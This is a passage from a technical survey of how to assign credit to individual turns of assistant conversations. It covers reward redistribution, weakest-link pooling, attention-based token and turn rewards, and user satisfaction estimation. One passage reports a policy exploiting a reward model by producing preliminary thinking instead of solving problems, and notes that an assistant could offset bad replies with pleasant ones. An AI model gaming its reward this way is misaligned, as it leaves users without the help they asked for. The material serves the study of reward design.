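The four models differ in where the rewards come from. The simplest scores each step without memory and adds up the results. Another reads the whole trajectory with an LSTM and predicts the total from its final state, so its step rewards are the changes in that prediction, much as in RUDDER. A third outputs a reward from the LSTM's memory at each step and trains on the sum of these rewards. The fourth does the same but also gives the reward network direct access to the current step. In the Key task, their mean squared errors over ten runs were:

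| Model | Error of the total | Error of the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Changes in the predicted total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Rewards from memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Rewards from memory and current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted totals best had step rewards about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory, although its reward error varied widely between runs. Early and colleagues' explanation is that training never used its step rewards, which they calculated afterwards. The fourth model predicted both totals and step rewards best on average across the five tasks.

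It was also the best for training agents. Agents that learned from its rewards and could read its memory came closest in performance to agents given the true rewards and hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with this model reliably learned to hover. Agents that received the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, so a policy needs access to whatever its rewards depend on, which a language model has if it reads the full history.

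The test conditions were favourable. The labels were exact totals, and on all tasks but Lunar Lander the trajectories came from random movements. Random movements separate causes that always occur together in a log of competent conversations. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough for the memory. For Lunar Lander, they reported results for only the better half of the trained models. When they swapped labels between trajectories, the fourth model generally held up until at least 30% of the labels were wrong, but real users' ratings could be less accurate than that.

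The method also assumes that the hidden state depends on events but doesn't influence them. A user's annoyance, however, affects their next message. This gives the reward model useful evidence of the annoyance, but it also puts conversations outside the class of problems for which Early and colleagues designed the method.

### The collapse onto the last history

Pooling can fail in a new way once a model reads the full history at every turn. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, when they trained models to find errors in mathematical solutions using only whether the final answer was right. Each instance is a history, which is the solution up to a given step. Histories are labelled 0 until the first error and 1 from then on, since later steps build on the error. A solution is therefore wrong exactly when at least one of its histories contains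 an error, which is the standard assumption.

The maximum, which seems the obvious pooling function here, lets the model judge only the finished solution, because the last history contains all the steps. If the first of three steps is wrong, the correct estimates are (1, 1, 1), but a model that outputs (0, 0, 1) has the same maximum and therefore the same loss. On wrong solutions, the model's estimates did stay near zero until they rose sharply at the last step. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. A reward model for conversations could learn to do the same, which resembles the explaining away that RUDDER has to counter.

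Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced the maximum with the softmax-weighted sum. For the estimates (0, 0, 1), this gives

$$P = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + 2},$$

which is 0.58 at a temperature of 1 and 0.987 at a temperature of 0.2. The loss is 0.55 in the first case and 0.013 in the second, while (1, 1, 1) has a loss of zero. The model now gains something by also raising its estimates for earlier histories.

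Unfortunately, the loss falls just as much when the error is really in the third step and (0, 0, 1) is the correct answer. The same correct openings also occur in solutions that end well, where a high error estimate increases the loss. At a low temperature, this opposing effect is stronger, because a high error estimate for a correct opening then reduces the loss very little in solutions that fail. But detecting a real error early also reduces the loss very little, so training becomes harder.

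The paper's theorem makes the first half of this argument exact. It requires the standard assumption to hold without exceptions, and it requires a constant $M$ such that, for any set of error-free histories,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad bag containing one of them})}{\Pr(\text{good bag containing one of them})} \le M.$$

For a single history, this means that the history leads to a good result with probability at least $1/(1+M)$. If this holds and the temperature is low enough, the true labels are the only estimates that minimise the expected loss, except on histories that never occur. The proof uses a temperature below $1/(2(u+1))$, where $u e^u = (N-1)/e$ and $N$ is the largest number of steps. For ten steps, this limit is about 0.24, and a large $M$ lowers it.

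This applies to the best possible model with unlimited data, which training may not reach. In their main experiments, Jia, Fang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which the proof does not cover. At that temperature, the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, and the booking's $P$ is 0.47, closer to the mean of 0.37 than to the maximum of 0.8. They also treat the weights as constants when calculating the gradient, because otherwise an early wrong guess about where the error is reinforces itself. In a separate test, this change raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

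### How well it locates errors

The main test uses ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score combines accuracy at finding the exact step of the first error in wrong solutions with accuracy at finding no error in correct ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Jia, Fang and colleagues reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best other method that learns from final answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.6 and 30.9. The larger model located 51% of first errors in grade-school problems, 33% in harder competition problems and 11% in the hardest set.

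Results were much better in another experiment with cleaner labels, where a solution counted as bad if human annotators had found any error in it, regardless of its final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 such labels at a temperature of 0.2 scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on a label for every step. The base model and the data also changed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the labels. On questions from 14 subjects, including law and psychology, the method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on step labels.

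To choose the temperature for conversations, a developer would need at least some conversations with labelled turns. Jia, Fang and colleagues chose it by testing how well the model located errors in one part of ProcessBench, because final answers alone couldn't guide the choice. The best value also varied, from 1 in the main experiments to 0.03 for the 14 subjects.

### Does the weakest link decide a conversation?

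Unlike a final answer in mathematics, which is right or wrong, the booking has a graded score of 6. No threshold for separating good scores from bad ones works well here. With a threshold of 5, the booking with the slip and the clean one both count as good, so the model learns that naming the wrong city is harmless. With a threshold of 6.5, the booking with the slip counts as just as bad as a conversation that scored 1. We could instead fit the graded score directly and read $p_t$ as the severity of a failure, but the theorem covers only yes-or-no labels.

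The assumption also requires every bad conversation to contain a bad turn. However, a conversation can score a 3 because all ten replies are dull but acceptable, and a model trained under this assumption will label one of them a failure without good grounds. The mean or sum of the turn scores describes this case better.

Repairs are a more basic problem. An error in a straightforward proof is never corrected, but the booking assistant corrects the city in turn 2. Labels that stay at 1 after the first failure can't show that the apology helped. For reasoning that backtracks, Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest removing whatever the model has retracted and estimating the probability of an error in what remains. A drop in this estimate then marks a successful repair. They haven't tested the idea, and for conversations it removes too much. Without the mistake and its correction, the booking should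 score 7, but the user gave it a 6 because people remember a mistake even when the result is right.

Error-free histories must also have a reasonable chance of ending well. Suppose the assistant correctly reports that every restaurant is full, and users who hear this always give a low score. No finite $M$ covers this history, and the model will learn to treat the correct report as a failure.

Finally, the labels have to be reliable. Solutions sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of their correct training solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. These mislabeled solutions resemble bad conversations that users rated well. The experiment didn't test the opposite error, where users give good conversations bad ratings, for instance because they were already angry. Under the weakest-link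 assumption, this error may do more damage, since each bad rating trains the model to give a low score to at least one turn even though no turn failed.

The assumption is most plausible for failures that users can't forgive and the assistant can't undo, such as sending money to the wrong account. A recurrent sum describes ordinary conversations better, but many more sets of turn rewards then fit the scores equally well.

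### Training a policy on its worst turn

The weakest-link rule can also replace the sum when a policy learns from turn rewards that already exist. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, did this for mathematics, with a reward model trained on human labels for each step. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward, the total that normally credits step $t$ gives way to

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

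In practice, they multiply each reward by a softmax weight that favours low rewards, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

Training with ordinary sums collapsed almost at once. The reward model gave high rewards to preliminary thinking, so the policy learned to think and never solve the problem. One example solution had three steps of thinking followed by six steps with errors. Sums made the thinking more likely, while the minimum made all nine steps less likely and reduced the first wrong step most. Training with the minimum performed about as well as training on checked final answers, in 30% of the training steps. An assistant trained on sums could similarly learn to offset a bad reply with a string of pleasant ones, which the minimum prevents.

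It also removes the reward for correcting a mistake well. Subtracting the midpoint of 5 turns the booking's quality ratings of 2, 9 and 9 into −3, +4 and +4, so the three turns receive −3, 0 and 0. The apology would receive the same 0 if it were barely adequate and rated +1. The assistant would still learn not to follow a mistake with something worse.

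## Attention weights as shares of the score

A developer who pools turns with a fixed rule, such as the mean or the maximum, decides in advance how users combine their impressions of a conversation. With attention pooling, a network learns the rule from the scores. It gives each turn a non-negative *attention weight*, and the weights add up to 1, so they can look like shares of the score.

### From turns to a prediction

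*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* sets out how this works. A network represents each turn as a vector $h_t$. A second, smaller network with learned parameters $w$ and $V$ computes a relevance score $e_t$ from each vector, and a softmax converts these scores into weights $a_t$. The weighted sum of the vectors, $z$, then goes into a last network $g$, which predicts the conversation score:

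$$e_t = w^{\top}\tanh(V h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \hat S = g(z).$$

If the booking's three turns have relevance scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, their exponentials are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Training only optimizes the accuracy of $\hat S$, and there are no labels for the weights. The paper applies the method to tissue images and treats the weights as a proxy for patch labels. Ideally, the patches with cancer get high weights in an image labelled cancerous. But the weights also add up to 1 in a healthy image, and in a conversation where no turn stood out.

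Satisfaction models for dialogue use the same mechanism, including one for Alexa that attends over estimated turn ratings. In *A Speaker Turn-Aware Multi-Task Adversarial Network for Joint User Satisfaction Estimation* (2024), the model for customer service chats masks the staff's messages and attends only to the customer's, because these are more informative about satisfaction. This is sensible for prediction, but for training an assistant it puts the weight on the customer's complaint instead of the reply that provoked it.

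### Weight times score

The simplest way to turn weights into rewards is to multiply each one by the conversation score, $r_t = a_t S$. For the booking this gives 3, 1.8 and 1.2, so the turn with the wrong city gets the largest reward, even though its weight is high because it is evidence of a failure. The right city would get less attention. If its weight is 0.4 in the booking without the mistake, its reward is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so one-turn training reinforces the wrong city more than the right one.

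Subtracting an average score first allows negative rewards, but all turns of a conversation still share one sign:

| Turn | Weight | Weight × 6 | Weight × (6 − 7) | Weight × (6 − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong city | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2. Apology and correction | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3. Confirmation | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Training discourages both the slip and the correction if the average is 7, but encourages both if it is 5, the slip more strongly. The method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) has the same property because it multiplies positive and negative advantages by the same relevance weights. In the earlier group of four bookings, GRPO gave all three turns an advantage of 0.63. If half of that advantage were allocated by attention weight, the slip's advantage would rise to 0.79, which is worse than uniform credit.

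Centred scores are defensible because slips occur more often in conversations with below-average scores. Over many conversations, a slip's average reward is therefore negative, and a large weight strengthens that signal. But corrections occur only after slips, so their average reward is also negative unless training compares each correction with other replies to the same history.

### A reward model's own attention

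The best-known version of the idea works on the tokens of a single response. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start with a reward model that scores complete responses. The model is a transformer, a network built from layers of attention. They take the last layer's attention weights at the point where the model predicts the score, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and give each token its weight times the score. This method, called attention-based credit (ABC), adds almost no computation because the model already computes the weights.

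Chan and colleagues argue that ABC preserves the optimal policy. Their potential for an unfinished response is the final score times the weights of all tokens so far,

$$\Phi(h_t) = S\sum_{s \le t} a_s,$$

and its change from one token to the next is exactly the ABC reward. However, a potential may depend only on the history, while the score and the weights depend on the finished text. The proof gets around this by treating the rest of the response as determined by the policy, which is true only if the policy always picks its most likely token.

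Part of the conclusion still holds. Because the weights add up to 1, every complete response keeps its total, and the ranking of policies by average total stays the same. But a single reply can still get the wrong credit. Suppose the booking assistant can end at turn 3 with either a clear confirmation or a garbled one. The clear one leads to a score of 6 and gets a weight of 0.2, so it earns 1.2. The garbled one leads to a score of 5 but gets a weight of 0.4 because it stands out, so it earns 2. Whole-conversation training counts only the rewards from turn 3 onwards for this reply, so it favours the garbled one. The extra reward comes from the first two turns, whose combined share falls from 4.8 to 3.

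In experiments, ABC beat ordinary training with one reward at the end, but often not by much more than an even split of the score did. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | ABC | Even split | Reward at the end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In dialogue, splitting the score evenly brought most of the gain. Attention clearly helped with film reviews, where a few words of praise or complaint convey the sentiment. An automatic judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary training 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report how often it preferred them to responses from the even split.

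They acknowledge the sign problem but suggest that it does limited harm, because a response with both good and bad parts has a reward near zero. This depends on where zero falls on the scale, and a user's rating of 6 out of 10 is not close to zero. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection and add that the last layer's attention misses what the model computed in earlier layers.

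### Rewards with a sign

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model's internal states, which contain more information than its attention weights. It applies the model's final scoring step to the internal state after every token, and rewards each token with the change in the predicted score. This is RUDDER's rule with an existing reward model as the predictor. The rewards can be negative, and they add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The model learned to score only complete responses, so its scores for partial responses may not be good forecasts.

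On a question-answering dataset, the starting model averaged −1.8 on the reward model's scale. Ordinary PPO raised this to 1.5 and RED to 3.5, while ABC reached only −0.4. With a newer base model, ABC (2.48) did no better than the starting model (2.51), while PPO reached 3.97 and RED 5.63. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that attention weights don't capture what the reward model rewards. Their results conflict with those of Chan and colleagues, who used other models. On summaries of Reddit posts, which both papers tested, ABC scored slightly above ordinary PPO in Chan and colleagues' experiments and slightly below it in Li, Li and colleagues' experiments. Attention-based credit is therefore at least unreliable.

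Much of RED's benefit may come from having frequent rewards, so its success is weaker evidence of accurate credit than it seems. Li, Li and colleagues added random noise as large as the normal spread of the token rewards, and corrected the last reward to keep the total the same. Training still beat PPO with a single final reward.

Attention pooling can also supply a sign if we look at what the weights multiply. If $g$ is linear, the prediction is $\sum_t a_t v_t$, where $v_t = g(h_t)$ is the score that the network would predict from turn $t$'s vector alone. Let these values be 4, 8 and 8 for the booking. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction is 6. Relative to an average score of 7, the turns contribute

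$$0.5\,(4-7) = -1.5, \qquad 0.3\,(8-7) = +0.3, \qquad 0.2\,(8-7) = +0.2,$$

which adds up to the missing point. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, use a similar idea for games and simulated robots. They train a transformer to predict an episode's total reward, set all but one of the attention weights behind the prediction to zero, and use the output as the reward for the remaining step. Nothing forces these rewards to add up to the total, and Holmes and Chi say openly that only practical results justify the method.

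### From tokens to turns

Researchers have recently moved the idea from tokens to turns, mostly for agents with a checkable task. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the attention of the policy itself. It measures how much each step of an episode attends to each earlier step, then traces these links backwards from the last step, so that a step can also earn credit indirectly. Credit shrinks by 15% per link, and a correction reduces the share of recent steps. With $p_t$ for the resulting share, $R$ for the outcome between 0 and 1, and $\bar R$ for a running average of outcomes, each step before the last gets an extra reward of

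$$s_t = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar R)\,p_t.$$

The confidence factor $C$, between 0 and 1, is small if the last step hardly attends to earlier ones, if the shares are nearly even, or if the network's layers disagree. The last step keeps the full outcome reward. The extra rewards change the total, so *AttnSR* doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. The extra rewards within an episode also all have the same sign, as in the table above.

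On household tasks in a text environment, PPO solved 250 of 274 test tasks and PPO with *AttnSR* solved 266. A control that gave later steps larger shares, regardless of attention, solved 253. This suggests that the placement of the rewards mattered, although the control also lacked the confidence factor. Gains on science tasks were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and there was no clear gain in online shopping. Each method was trained only once. Chan and colleagues had also tried the policy's attention on film reviews, where it did about as well as ordinary training.

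*TAMTRL* (2026), which trains models to compress long texts over several turns, keeps the formula of weight times score but takes the weights from a teacher model's probabilities. If the final answer is wrong, every turn gets a reward of zero, even the good ones. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025) rewards a reply for attending to the important parts of the history and penalizes repetition. It has no conversation score to divide, and an assistant could meet its criteria perfectly while giving a wrong answer.

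### Does a weight measure influence?

Suppose we give up on the sign and read a weight only as a measure of how much a turn mattered. This still requires three claims:

- The vector for a turn represents that turn and not its neighbours.
- A turn with a larger weight has more influence on the predicted score.
- Whatever influences the prediction also influenced the user.

The claim about vectors fails for most language models, because the network has already read the earlier turns when it represents the current one. The vector for the confirmation may also encode the slip, so a large weight on turn 3 could be a response to turn 1. In the extreme case, the last vector summarises the whole conversation, much as models that use the maximum collapse onto the last history. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced attention through solutions to mathematics problems and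 found that the tokens with the most attention flowing through them were typically punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols. These tokens don't solve the problem themselves, but a model can use them to collect information from earlier text.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether words with higher attention weights have more influence on a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying film reviews, then removed one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between a word's weight and this change was about 0.3 for film reviews and about 0.1 for one set of newsgroup posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations were on average 0.375 higher in simpler networks that represent each word separately, so the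 weak correlations are probably due in large part to vectors that mix information from several words.

They also found that very different weights often give the same prediction. One review got the same confidently negative prediction whether most of the attention was on "waste" or on "was". In the booking, for example, if the values are 4, 8 and 8, weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both predict a 6, but the second set gives the apology no weight. If the vectors are so mixed that all three values are 6, any weights predict a 6.

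Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes them. Even if other weights also work, the trained ones can still be meaningful as one explanation among several. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the trained weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. This model's F1 for detecting diabetes in hospital records was 0.75 with the trained weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights from a network trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

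But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention weights correlate only weakly with influence on the output, and this matters more for turn rewards than the dispute over alternative weights. They also propose retraining the network with all weights equal, a check any developer can run. On two sets of news texts, this hardly lowered performance, so the learned weights can't explain the network's performance there.

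Later work suggests that the answer depends on the network and the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that networks could be trained with alternative weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), training that kept each vector close to its own word made predictions depend more on the weights. For short film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 5 points in the ordinary network and 18 in the modified one. A developer could represent turns separately for the same reason, but the network then could not distinguish a needed apology from a needless one.

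The claim about the user is the hardest to test. A network may attend to "perfect, thanks" because it predicts a good score, even though the user had decided on the score before typing it. Zhang proves that even the sign of an action's effect can't always be determined from text, actions and outcomes. For example, an assistant might phone some restaurants and book others online, depending on information missing from the transcript, and all its bookings might succeed. It could be that phoning always works and online booking would have failed at the restaurants it phoned, or the reverse. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so attention weights computed from them can't show which method is better.

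### Choosing which turns to inspect

Attention weights are more useful for finding turns to inspect than for assigning rewards to them. In the booking example, a developer who opens the turn with the largest weight will see the wrong city there and recognize the mistake without a formula. In a conversation of 159 turns, a shortlist of the ten turns with the largest weights would save most of the reading.

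Dong and colleagues provide evidence that such a shortlist can be better than a random selection. They count only the attention paths that reach the answer, because much of the raw attention leads to text that never affects the answer, and because raw attention favours tokens near the end. To test the ranking, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in a solution and let the model continue. The final answer changed in 46% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most attention flowing through them along these paths, 30% for random tokens and 15% for those with the least. Blocking random tokens changed the answer nearly two thirds as often as blocking the top-ranked ones, so the ranking is informative but rough.

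For conversations, a fair test would compare the shortlist with randomly chosen turns and with the last few turns, which often carry much of the information about the score. A shortlist also reduces the computation needed to measure influence directly, since a developer can remove or replace each of ten turns and predict the score again, instead of doing this for all 159.

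## Estimating satisfaction turn by turn in voice assistants and customer service

Companies that run voice assistants and customer service systems often estimate user satisfaction at each turn, so that they can find failing features or bring in human staff before a customer gives up. Satisfaction at a turn differs from the turn's contribution to the conversation score. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* gives the example of a user who books a cab. The assistant asks for the time and then quotes the price, and both turns are rated 5 out of 5. The user then cancels, but the assistant confirms the booking anyway and charges $50, so the third turn is rated 1. The whole conversation is also rated 1, although its turn ratings average 3.7, so the two satisfactory turns did not raise the final score.

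Conversation quality is hard to estimate from turn ratings. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), researchers at Alexa found that a model trained on experts' ratings of whole conversations predicted such ratings better than methods that only aggregate turn-level features.

### Two ways to rate a turn

*Interaction Quality* is a rating of the conversation up to and including the current turn. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, defined it for calls to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Three students rated 4,885 exchanges from 200 calls on a scale from 1 to 5. Every call starts at 5, and the rating normally changes by at most one point per exchange, so it recovers slowly after a long bad stretch. Raters could take off two points for sudden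 anger, or go straight to 1 if the caller hung up in frustration. Schmitt and colleagues used trained raters because they expected callers' own ratings to fluctuate too much. The three raters still gave three different ratings to 21% of the exchanges. The final label for each exchange is the median of the three ratings.

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced *Response Quality*, which rates each of Alexa's replies independently of how well the earlier turns went. In a later wording of the scale, a reply gets a 5 if the assistant understands the request and satisfies it completely and efficiently, and a 1 if the assistant fails to understand it. Annotators see the full conversation and use the user's reaction, such as repeating a request, as evidence. The ratings therefore involve hindsight,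 though no turn's rating depends on another's.

For the booking conversation, annotators might give these ratings:

| Turn | Interaction Quality | Change | Response Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong city | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 2. Apology and correction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Confirmation | 5 | +1 | 5 |

Interaction Quality rates the conversation so far, like a potential. Its changes add up to the last rating minus 5, so they suit whole-conversation training if the developer wants to maximise the last rating. Response Quality, like all quality ratings, has a weakness in such training because extra turns add points. But Interaction Quality can fail to reflect how serious a mistake is. Under the one-point rule, sending money to the wrong account may lower the rating no more than asking a clumsy question, unless the caller reacts strongly.

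Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained dialogue policies on estimated Interaction Quality. With $q$ for the estimate after the last of $T$ turns, the reward for the whole conversation is

$$R = 5(q-1) - T.$$

The booking with the slip ends at 5 and gets 20 − 3 = 17, while a clean booking in two turns gets 18, so the booking with the slip loses only one point, for the extra turn the slip caused. In simulations of five other domains, such as hotels and laptops, policies trained with an estimator from the bus calls succeeded about as often as policies rewarded for task success, and had higher estimated satisfaction.

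Ultes also found a flaw in how researchers had tested such estimators. Each history in a call is a separate training example, so a random split puts parts of the same call in both the training and the test data. With this split, the estimator correctly identified an average of 75% of the exchanges at each rating level. When no test call appeared in the training data, the average fell to 54%.

### Why Amazon changed the rating scheme

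Alexa users switch between tasks within a conversation. For example, someone might book cinema tickets, ask about rain, order a cab and cancel an appointment. The Interaction Quality guidelines require raters to judge independent requests separately, so raters first have to decide where each new request begins.

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* compared the schemes in a study with eight users and 30 assigned goals. Users rated each reply (Response Quality) for half of the goals and the interaction so far (Interaction Quality) for the other half. Three annotators then rated the same turns under the matching scheme. Their Response Quality ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another and 0.76 with the users' ratings. For Interaction Quality, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.32. Annotators also hardly agreed on where new requests began (kappa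 of 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement).

The study was small, and the two schemes covered different goals. But the three raters of the bus calls reached a correlation of 0.72 with Interaction Quality, so switching between tasks is a plausible cause of the low agreement. Response Quality also depends on expertise, since three novice annotators reached a correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.94.

### Learning from turn and session ratings together

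The 2020 Alexa study combined experts' Response Quality ratings with users' session ratings. Its 3,129 sessions covered 28 domains and two assistants, one made of separate components and the other a single neural network. About half of the users were experienced, a third had some experience, and the rest were novices.

The model reads the conversation in both directions with a recurrent network and predicts a rating for each turn. It then averages these predictions with attention weights and combines the result with a summary of the whole conversation to predict the session rating. With $L_t$ and $L_d$ for the mean squared errors on turn and session ratings, training minimises

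$$L = \frac{L_t}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{L_d}{2\sigma_d^2} + \log \sigma_t + \log \sigma_d.$$

The network learns the noise levels $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$ along with its other parameters. Raising a noise level reduces the weight of the corresponding error, and the logarithms stop the network from raising both levels without limit. For a given error $L$, the best choice is $\sigma^2 = L$, so each $\sigma^2$ settles near the error the model can't remove. The learned ratio of $\sigma_d^2$ to $\sigma_t^2$ was 1.2, which gave errors on session ratings about 17% less weight than errors on turn ratings. This could mean that users rate less consistently than experts, or that their ratings depend on things the model can't observe.

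These are the correlations between predicted and actual session ratings, on test sessions from both assistants:

| Model | Uses turn labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 0.43 ± 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| Gradient boosting with average predicted turn rating | Yes | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Recurrent network with sentence embeddings | No | 0.66 ± 0.06 |
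| Joint model | Yes | 0.70 ± 0.06 |

The joint model improved on the baseline network by 0.27 and on the best gradient boosting model by 0.07. Most of the 0.27 gain probably came from sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of what the user and the assistant said. A network with embeddings but no turn labels reached 0.66, and its confidence interval overlaps the joint model's.

The joint model learned its turn ratings from expert labels, and the study didn't test whether the models without turn labels could identify bad turns, so the results don't show that session ratings are enough to learn turn ratings. It is also hard to tell from the joint model's attention weights which turns mattered. In a sample conversation of twelve turns, the weights range from 0.073 to 0.090, when equal weights would be 0.083. Applying them changes the average predicted turn rating from 2.65 to 2.5.

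### Learning from session labels alone

In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* (2010), Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues made an early attempt to do without turn labels. They trained a separate statistical model for each overall rating, using the conversations that received it, then combined the models to find which rating each step of a conversation most resembled. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the resulting turn ratings were closer to random than those of a model trained on turn labels. A similar attempt with a music retrieval system achieved an average F-score of 0.252, against a baseline of 0.20.

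Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, wanted to rank ongoing chats so that the unhappiest customers would get human help first. They used reinforcement learning on 1,294 customer service sessions, 840 labeled "satisfied" and 454 "dissatisfied". After each turn, a network outputs a positive or negative increment, and the running sum is the estimated satisfaction so far.

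The learner is the estimator, and its actions are the increments. Each training episode contains one satisfied and one dissatisfied session. The estimator samples each increment from a normal distribution centered on the network's output, with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. At the end of each session, it receives a reward of +1 if the satisfied session has the higher total, and −1 otherwise.

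Despite the reinforcement learning, this method has the same limits as fitting a sum. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the sums of the network's outputs for the satisfied and the dissatisfied session, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ their numbers of turns. The sampled increments don't influence later outputs, so both totals are normally distributed, and the probability of the right order is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sigma\sqrt{T_1 + T_2}}\right),$$

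where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Maximising the expected reward means maximising $P$, which depends only on the totals and the lengths. Increments of (−2, +2, +1) and (0, 0, +1) therefore earn the same expected reward. As in CASPI, which learned from pairs of dialogues, the comparisons leave the division among turns to the network.

On complete sessions, the estimator ranked a satisfied customer above a dissatisfied one 85.9% of the time, with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points because the test set had only about 194 sessions. Liang and colleagues also cut sessions off several turns before the end. Their method beat supervised models at every cut-off, and its lead was larger at earlier cut-offs. The supervised models were trained mostly on complete sessions, and adding partial sessions to their training data narrowed the gap.

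The early predictions show that the running total is a useful forecast, but there were no human turn labels to test whether the increments reflect the quality of replies. Removing the text of the conversation lowered the result from 85.9% to 82.6%, while removing the category of the user's request lowered it to 78.3%. When a customer opens with a complaint, the increment may therefore be negative whatever the assistant replies. A negative increment of this kind is useful for assigning human staff, but as a turn reward it would penalise the reply for the customer's reason for calling.

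### Satisfaction as a budget

Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, model satisfaction as patience that the user spends. A user starts with a budget $b$ that depends on the task, since people tolerate more mistakes when planning a trip than when setting an alarm. Every turn has a cost $c_t$, which is always positive. The user leaves when the task is done or the budget runs out, so a successful conversation must satisfy

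$$b - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \ge 0,$$

and a failed one must satisfy

$$b - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} c_t > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t < 0.$$

Training penalises budgets and costs that violate these conditions.

The moment when a user gives up contains information that a final score lacks. Suppose users start a booking with a budget of 5, and each wrong city deducts the same amount $c$. If they stay after one wrong city but leave after a second in a row, then $c < 5$ and $2c > 5$, so $c$ is between 2.5 and 5. Only ratios are meaningful, because doubling all budgets and deductions doesn't change when users leave. Li and colleagues fix the scale by choosing a minimum deduction per turn.

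They tested the method on simulated users with known costs. One such user disliked long lists, so the cost of each turn was 1 plus 1 for each piece of information in it. With the right minimum cost, the model estimated true costs of 1 to 5 as 1.04, 1.79, 2.96, 3.69 and 4.62. Without the condition that patience lasts until the second-to-last turn, the estimates were worse, at 1.41, 2.25, 4.56, 5.14 and 6.58. An assistant trained for another kind of user succeeded with this user in 11.1% of conversations, and retraining it on the estimated costs raised that to 40.5%.

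The simulation favoured the method because the user followed the budget rule exactly and the costs depended on a simple count that occurred in many combinations. The test with people used 1,500 crowdworker conversations, 1,200 of them for training, and had no turn-level labels. The remaining budget correlated at 0.92 with the workers' ratings of how appropriate the replies were, but this checks only the total. Some successful conversations ended with no budget left, perhaps because paid workers have a reason to continue after their patience has run out.

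Because all costs are positive, the model also can't represent an apology that restores some of the user's patience. In the booking, the correction can at best have a small cost. Liang and colleagues' increments can be positive, so they at least allow for repairs.

### Ratings and signals from real users

People who volunteer a rating may differ from the many who don't. Suppose half of all users would give the booking with the slip an 8 and half would give it a 4, but 30% of the annoyed users leave a rating and only 10% of the pleased ones do. The true average is 6, while the average of the ratings received is

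$$\frac{0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 8}{0.3 + 0.1} = 5.$$

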